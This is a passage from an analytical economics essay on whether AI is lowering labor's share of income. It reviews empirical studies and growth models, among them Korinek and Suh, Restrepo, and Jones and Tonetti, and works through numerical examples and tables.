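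With the 2020s average of 55.6 percent as a rough stand-in for 2022, the labor share has fallen 2.9 points to 52.7 percent. The table also includes the $8 billion loss that Apollo's looser definition of an exposed job implies, and a much more pessimistic case in which workers in exposed jobs earn a third of all pay and all lose 4.9 percent of it, the gap Azar and colleagues found between highly exposed and little exposed occupations.

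| Assumption | Lost pay per year | Points of labor share | Part of the 2.9-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, looser definition | $8 billion | 0.03 | 1% |
| Apollo, main estimate | $28 billion | 0.11 | 4% |
| A third of all pay falls by 4.9 percent | $216 billion | 0.86 | 30% |
| Loss needed to explain everything | $727 billion | 2.9 | 100% |

If the fall is measured from mid-2025 instead, when the share was about 54.5 percent, Apollo's main estimate would explain about 6 percent of it. Either way, the pay loss Apollo estimated is far too small to have caused the record low.

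Edlich and Slok call their figure a conservative lower bound. It covers only about 3.7 percent of the labor force, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). Like other wage data, it also leaves out people who were never hired.

More importantly, the calculation holds output fixed. Suppose AI raised nonfarm output by 2 percent, or about $500 billion, and workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar, as Makridis and Johnston found in exposed industries. Workers would earn $145 billion more, but the labor share would fall by almost half a point, four times the effect of Apollo's wage loss, without anyone taking a pay cut. So AI could have lowered the labor share much more than the wage studies suggest.

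The test can also overstate the drop in the labor share. If competition forced employers to pass the whole $28 billion on to customers through lower prices, the value of output would fall along with pay, and the labor share would drop by only about 0.05 points.

### AI patents and labor income in Europe

European data, unlike the American total, allow a comparison between places that developed a lot of AI and places that developed little. Minniti and colleagues studied 273 regions from 2000 to 2017. They counted each region's AI patent applications per worker, giving older patents less weight, and tested whether the labor share fell further where AI patents grew faster. They adjusted for fixed differences between regions, for events that affected all regions in the same year, and for factors such as investment, research spending and other patents.

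In the paper's estimates, doubling a region's AI patents goes with a labor share 0.5 to 1.6 percent lower. These figures are slightly too high because they are taken directly from the elasticities. An elasticity of −0.016 means that a 1 percent increase in patents goes with a 0.016 percent fall in the share, which compounds to 1.1 percent over a doubling. The corrected low end is about 0.3 percent.

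Patents in general, and those in older information technology, were associated with a higher labor share. AI patents were the exception, so the result doesn't simply reflect differences between inventive regions and others. Minniti and colleagues suggest that workers usually share in the rents from an invention but got less from AI.

The total effect was small. AI patenting accounts for a fall of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period, from an average labor share of about 52 percent. The paper sometimes calls these numbers percentages instead of percentage points. If they are percentages, the fall would be about half as large. The estimate for Ireland is as high as 0.6.

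For 2010 to 2017 the team also divided workers by education. The effects below use the paper's own reading of its elasticities.

| Education | Average share of regional income | Change in that share when AI patents double | Change in the group's share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or other higher education | 12.2% | −3.1% | None detected |
| Upper secondary | 23.6% | −3.3% | None detected |
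| Lower | 16.3% | −2.1% | +1.1% (borderline) |

Graduates kept their share of jobs but lost part of their share of income, which Minniti and colleagues interpret as lower pay. One would expect this if AI reduced professionals' rents. But the difference between graduates and the least educated is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be chance. The team also had no regional wages by education, so it estimated them from national averages for each industry and each region's mix of industries and skills. If engineers' pay fell in Munich but not elsewhere in German industry, these estimates would largely miss it.

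A follow-up by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) examines the ratio of what employers spend on high-skilled workers to what they spend on low-skilled workers. AI lowered that ratio by nearly 7 percent on average, mostly in countries that specialize in AI. About half of the drop came from wages and half from employment, whereas the earlier paper found no loss of jobs for graduates.

Both papers measure where companies invent AI, which can be far from where people use it. The first paper's data also end five years before ChatGPT, when AI patents mostly covered things like image recognition and product recommendations. Data on individual firms would be more informative. The Danish central bank's 2026 study comes closest to this. It found that hiring slowed while wages stayed the same, which would lower a firm's labor share if its sales held up.

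### Why the national share can't single out professionals

The labor share combines the pay of all workers, from surgeons to cashiers. Suppose that of every $100 produced, professionals earn $20, other workers $35 and owners $45. If professionals' income rises to $21 and other workers' falls to $32, the labor share drops from 55 to 53 percent. Owners gain $2, but professionals also gain $1.

Apollo's results look somewhat like this. The pay gap was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and absent in the highest-paid quarter, according to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*.

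The treatment of self-employed people makes the national figure even less useful here, because a professional can lose income while the labor share goes up. Suppose a doctor makes $400,000 a year from her own unincorporated practice. If she works 2,000 hours and the bureau's method values each hour at $50, it counts $100,000 of her income as labor income. She then sells the practice to a for-profit hospital chain and works there for a salary of $350,000. She earns $50,000 less, but measured labor income rises by $250,000. If she joins a nonprofit hospital instead, the measure excludes her income altogether.

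## What economic models predict if AI can do most skilled work

Most of the fall in the American labor share predates generative AI, so the past is a poor guide to a future in which AI does most skilled work. Economic models of that future predict long-run labor shares ranging from zero to 100 percent, mainly because their assumptions differ about the work left for people.

Nearly all of these models assume a competitive labor market, so they leave out bargaining and monopsony power.

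### How the elasticity of substitution divides income

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. Economists write it as σ, which here has nothing to do with customers' response to price. Suppose firms produce output *Y* from labor *L* and AI capital *A*, meaning chips, data centers and trained models:

*Y* = (*A*^*r* + *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

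One more unit of labor adds *Y*^(1−*r*) × *L*^(*r*−1) to output, and competition makes that the wage. Multiplying by *L* gives total wages of *Y*^(1−*r*) × *L*^*r*. The income of AI's owners has the same form, with *A* in place of *L*. Dividing one by the other leaves:

AI income / total wages = (*A*/*L*)^*r*

If σ is above 1, *r* is positive, so more AI raises its owners' income relative to wages and the labor share falls. If σ is below 1, *r* is negative and more AI raises the labor share. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

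The table starts with $100 of output, split equally, and then quadruples the amount of AI while the number of workers stays the same.

| Case | Output | Wages | AI owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| Four times the AI, σ = 2 | $225 | $75 | $150 | 33% |
| Four times the AI, σ = 1 | $200 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Four times the AI, σ = 0.5 | $160 | $128 | $32 | 80% |

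When σ is 2, firms can use the extra AI without many more people, so the income from each unit of AI falls by only 25 percent. When σ is 0.5, AI is of little use without people, so the income from each unit falls by 84 percent and most of the gain goes to workers, who are now the scarce input.

Wages rise in every case, even where the labor share drops to one third. With only these two inputs, extra AI can't lower wages, but with a third input it could.

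### When wages rise and the labor share falls

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, adds physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary equipment, which always receives 33 percent of income. A 1 percent increase in AI capital then has these percentage effects:

output: (1 − α) × *s*

wage: (1 − α − *r*) × *s*

labor share: −*r* × *s*

Here α is physical capital's share, 0.33, and *s* is AI's share of the combined income of labor and AI, 0.206 in the paper's calibration. The labor share falls if σ is above 1, but the wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, or about 3. Between those thresholds, the wage rises while the labor share falls.

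The paper sets σ at 2, which makes *r* 0.5. With these values, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labor share by about 1 percent, or roughly half a percentage point. If output starts at $100, workers get about 19 cents of the extra $1.38, AI's owners get 74 cents and the owners of physical capital get 46 cents. Workers get about 13 cents of each extra dollar, less than half the 29 cents that Makridis and Johnston found in exposed American industries.

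If σ were 5 and the starting shares were the same, the wage would fall by about 0.27 percent, because adding AI would be almost the same as adding workers who had to share the existing buildings and equipment. These calculations hold physical capital and working hours fixed. If firms built more offices and factories in response, wages would be higher.

The value of σ for AI is unknown. Wabenga Yango cites estimates for ordinary capital that mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.7, with one at about 1.3, and concludes that AI is unlikely to lower wages. But if the lower estimates applied to AI, AI would raise the labor share, contrary to the paper's prediction.

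In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel accept that capital and labor have been hard to substitute for each other, citing a review of 2,419 estimates. They expect this to change once AI and robots can do every job. The best reason to discount the past estimates is that they come from machines that need people to run them. A law firm gains little from buying each lawyer a second laptop, but an AI agent that can handle a case alone brings in revenue without another lawyer.

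### How wages could collapse before AI can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by difficulty, and in their model machines take over harder tasks as technology improves.

Suppose an economy has ten machines for every worker, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. While machines can do only half of the tasks, workers are scarce in the other half and earn far more than machines. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91 percent, every task gets the same amount of work, because ten machines cover ten elevenths and one worker covers the rest. Beyond that point, some workers have to compete with machines, and a worker earns only as much as a machine.

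In one of the paper's simulations with this ratio, total wages fall by about 85 percent as automation rises from about 83 percent of tasks to 91 percent. People are still essential for the remaining 9 percent, but there are too many of them for the work.

More machines would delay the collapse. With 20 machines per worker, the threshold is 95 percent instead of 91 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

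In a version where workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority of superstars earns more and more, while most workers' skills lose much of their value. Professionals could be in either group, depending on whether AI can do their hardest tasks.

### Why a worker might earn only what AI would cost

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as the ability of computers to do any work if they have enough computing power, though it may still be cheaper to leave some of that work to people. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or design, which doesn't. In the model, AI takes over part or all of every kind of bottleneck work as computing power grows without limit.

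People can still earn a living, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Suppose a surgeon earns $300 an hour, and AI with a robot could do all but one essential step of her work for $80 an hour. She keeps a scarcity rent because operations still require a surgeon for that step. Once AI can do that step too, her pay drops to $80 an hour, however large the economy has become.

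The labor share then depends on how much computing power exists. If replacing all human work would take one unit of computing power and the economy has nine more, labor receives at most 10 percent of income. With 99 more, it receives at most 1 percent. Wages are the same in both cases, but computer owners earn more in the second.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and live as they did before. Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing power at all. The collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh predict is compatible with this result because they measure it from a partly automated economy, in which machines have already made human work more valuable. In their model, wages after full automation equal wages with no automation.

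Today's economy is partly automated, so the second comparison is more relevant to someone working now. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, and add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid what they add to output.

### How a few remaining tasks could protect workers

Some tasks may stay out of AI's reach for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because a shortage of any one of them limits everything else. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If AI does a group of tasks in unlimited quantity, output is multiplied by:

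(1 / (1 − share of spending on those tasks))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In the example, cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of spending. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.5, output would rise by half, and if σ were 0.75, it would more than triple.

The formula also implies that professionals could lose their scarcity rents to other workers and owners of ordinary capital, such as electricians and landlords, instead of AI companies. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and owners of capital each receive $33 of every $100. AI then makes cognitive work so plentiful that it costs nothing, and output rises to $119. Cognitive workers and the owners of the AI that replaced them earn nothing from that work, while the other workers and the owners of ordinary capital each get about $60. If cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs, they would earn something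 but lower the pay of people already doing them.

Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of income in the very long run rises to 100 percent if machines eventually do everything. It falls to zero if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, and stays at around 36 percent if the tasks left for people shrink toward zero without ever disappearing. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues historical trends, the three futures look alike for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend. When they assume instead that all machines improve as fast as computers have, and that machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes around 2060.

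These results depend on a shaky measurement of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which the two economists got by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The table compares the long-run predictions.

| Model | Main assumption | Wages | Labor share |
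|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines can do everything within 5 or 20 years | Collapse before automation is complete | Falls to zero |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and computing power grows without limit | Can't exceed the cost of replacing the worker | Falls to zero |
| Trammell and Patel | AI and robots fully replace labor | Small next to income from capital | Falls to zero |
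| Jones and Tonetti, 3 percent of tasks never automated | The remaining tasks are essential | Eventually grow slowly | Rises to 100% |

### Why the smallest forecast is out of date

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu made a much more modest forecast, covering only ten years:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu assumed that about 20 percent of work is exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these assumptions and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report.

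AI has since advanced beyond Acemoglu's assumptions. The exposure scores date from early 2023, and the cost savings come from experiments with early models, including the call-center assistant. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The same study, which Thompson and colleagues cite, found that people would remain cheaper than AI at many such tasks for decades, even if AI's costs halved every year. Epoch AI estimates a much faster fall, 13-fold a year, but the cost of installing and checking an AI system doesn't fall that fast.

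The formula is still useful for moderate changes. If firms used AI for all of the exposed 20 percent and cut the cost by 40 percent, productivity would rise by 8 percent over a decade, or about 0.8 percent a year. The formula leaves out new products and faster research, which could add much more.

Weak links are now a better argument for slow growth than limits on what AI can do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that faster growth won't come until AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses that view while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast. Slow growth wouldn't protect everyone's pay, though. In the example with cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth while a third of income changes hands.

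### When the gains go to the people who build AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) treats AI as something people make rather than as a stock of capital. It divides workers into three groups. Substitutable workers, such as translators and legal clerks, do tasks that AI can take over. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI. Workers in the third group, such as doctors, teachers and managers, use AI but neither build it nor do tasks it can take over.

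As AI improves, pay falls for substitutable workers, rises faster than GDP for complementary workers and keeps pace with GDP for everyone else. A translator can't charge more than the AI that does the same work. The price of that AI depends on what its builders earn and how much AI each of them produces. While AI and substitutable workers are still competing for the same jobs, the model implies:

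builder's pay / substitutable worker's pay = (constant × AI productivity)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is the share of the cost of making AI that goes to complementary workers. If *c* is one half, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the pay gap. The number of workers in each group doesn't appear in the formula, so training more engineers wouldn't narrow the gap in this model.

The large share-based pay at AI companies fits this prediction. But the model contains no capital, so workers receive all of the income when AI producers compete. Owners gain only if one company has a monopoly on AI. The monopolist charges more, which slows adoption, so translators lose less and engineers gain less than under competition. The model is therefore useful for studying gaps between workers, but not for predicting labor's share of income.

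### How wage gaps can narrow while wealth gaps widen

If AI mostly replaces highly paid work, it could make wages more equal. The International Monetary Fund paper *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) studies this possibility with household data and a task model. High earners are more exposed to losing work to AI, which narrows wage gaps. But AI also makes many of them more productive, and they own more of the capital whose returns AI raises.

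Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 and has $1 million invested at 5 percent, while a cashier earns $40,000 and has no savings. AI cuts the lawyer's pay by a fifth, to $160,000, and doubles the return on her investments to 10 percent.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's pay | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Lawyer's income from investments | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cashier's pay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
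| Ratio of their pay | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Ratio of their total income | 6.25 | 6.5 |

The lawyer has lost pay but gained income, and if she saves the extra, the gap in wealth grows every year.

In the IMF model, firms choose how much AI to adopt. They save most by replacing expensive workers, so they adopt more AI where pay is high, which makes the rise in wealth inequality particularly large. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms automate high-rent jobs first for much the same reason. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) had already argued that studies of automation should cover income from wealth as well as wages, because automation can raise inequality by raising the return on wealth.

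The effect on income inequality could be large because people own capital much more unequally than they earn income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

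They expect inequality to keep growing after that, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to most people. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the essay combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether some investors earn higher returns. A labor share of zero wouldn't by itself make inequality grow forever, because if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the ratios between their fortunes would stay the same.

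### The strongest objections

New kinds of work kept people employed through earlier waves of automation, and this new work is central to Acemoglu and Restrepo's research. Korinek and Suh answer that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. Writing instructions for AI, for example, involves deciding what to ask for, reading the result and judging it. If AI can do each of those steps, it can do the new job from the start. New work therefore protects pay only if it includes something AI can't yet do, or if people learn it faster than AI does.

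Customers may also want a person even when a machine could do the job. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people don't watch sports just to see a ball move efficiently. Priests and judges might keep their jobs because society prefers humans in those roles, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong, and asks whether a parent would refuse better medical treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. The preference seems more likely to last in sport than in reading scans or checking accounts, where clients mostly want the right answer.

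Competition to build AI can remove owners' rents even as capital's share of national income keeps growing. In Wabenga Yango's calibration, 10 percent more AI lowers the rent on each unit by 4.65 percent, but owners collect about 5 percent more in total. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and eventually the same return as other capital.

Growth in computing power may also slow. According to Thompson and colleagues, the annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have more than made up for this. Their gains between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to having 22,000 times as much computing power, but these gains must also have a limit. Slower growth would postpone the fall in the labor share that Restrepo predicts.

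If land, minerals or energy become the scarce input, their owners could receive the income instead. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always need people. The fixed supply holds back investment, so automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. Restrepo's result that total wages won't fall also doesn't hold if workers have to compete with AI for land or energy.

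Their model fixes the resource owners' share at 10 percent, but the actual share could rise. If firms can't easily replace land and energy, the share going to landowners and energy producers would rise as AI becomes plentiful, by the same formula that raises the labor share when σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of global income at about 5 percent and see little evidence so far that it is growing.

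### Measurements that could tell the models apart

The labor share would be a slow test, since Jones and Tonetti's three futures look alike for decades. Spending on AI could be more informative. As the price of AI work falls, spending on it should rise relative to wages if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, spending should eventually fall, as it does for a product that gets cheaper faster than people find new uses for it.

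Wabenga Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent. If these figures were exact, the price of a unit of AI output would have fallen by almost 90 percent a year, and the implied elasticity would be about 1.4, above the threshold for a falling labor share. But much of that spending comes from firms trying AI for the first time or building for future customers, so it isn't a reliable measure of substitution.

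Pay in individual occupations would help distinguish Restrepo's model from the weak-link model. If AI can do all of a tax adviser's work for $30 an hour, Restrepo predicts that her pay will fall to about $30 an hour. If a few essential tasks still need her, the weak-link model predicts that those tasks will make up a growing share of the client's bill. Testing these predictions requires data on the full cost of AI work, including checking and liability, and on what professionals earn for the tasks they still do.

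Another useful measure would be how much human work goes into making AI capital. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One way would be to add up the wages paid at every stage of producing a server or robot, from the mine to the data center. Owners can't expand AI without hiring people while those wages are a large part of the cost, but if the wages approach zero, machines can multiply without more workers, as Trammell and Patel's argument requires.

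None of these measurements would show which households gain. To find out, researchers would need to link each worker's pay to the shares, property and businesses their household owns. Such data could show how many professionals have enough investment income to make up for lost pay.
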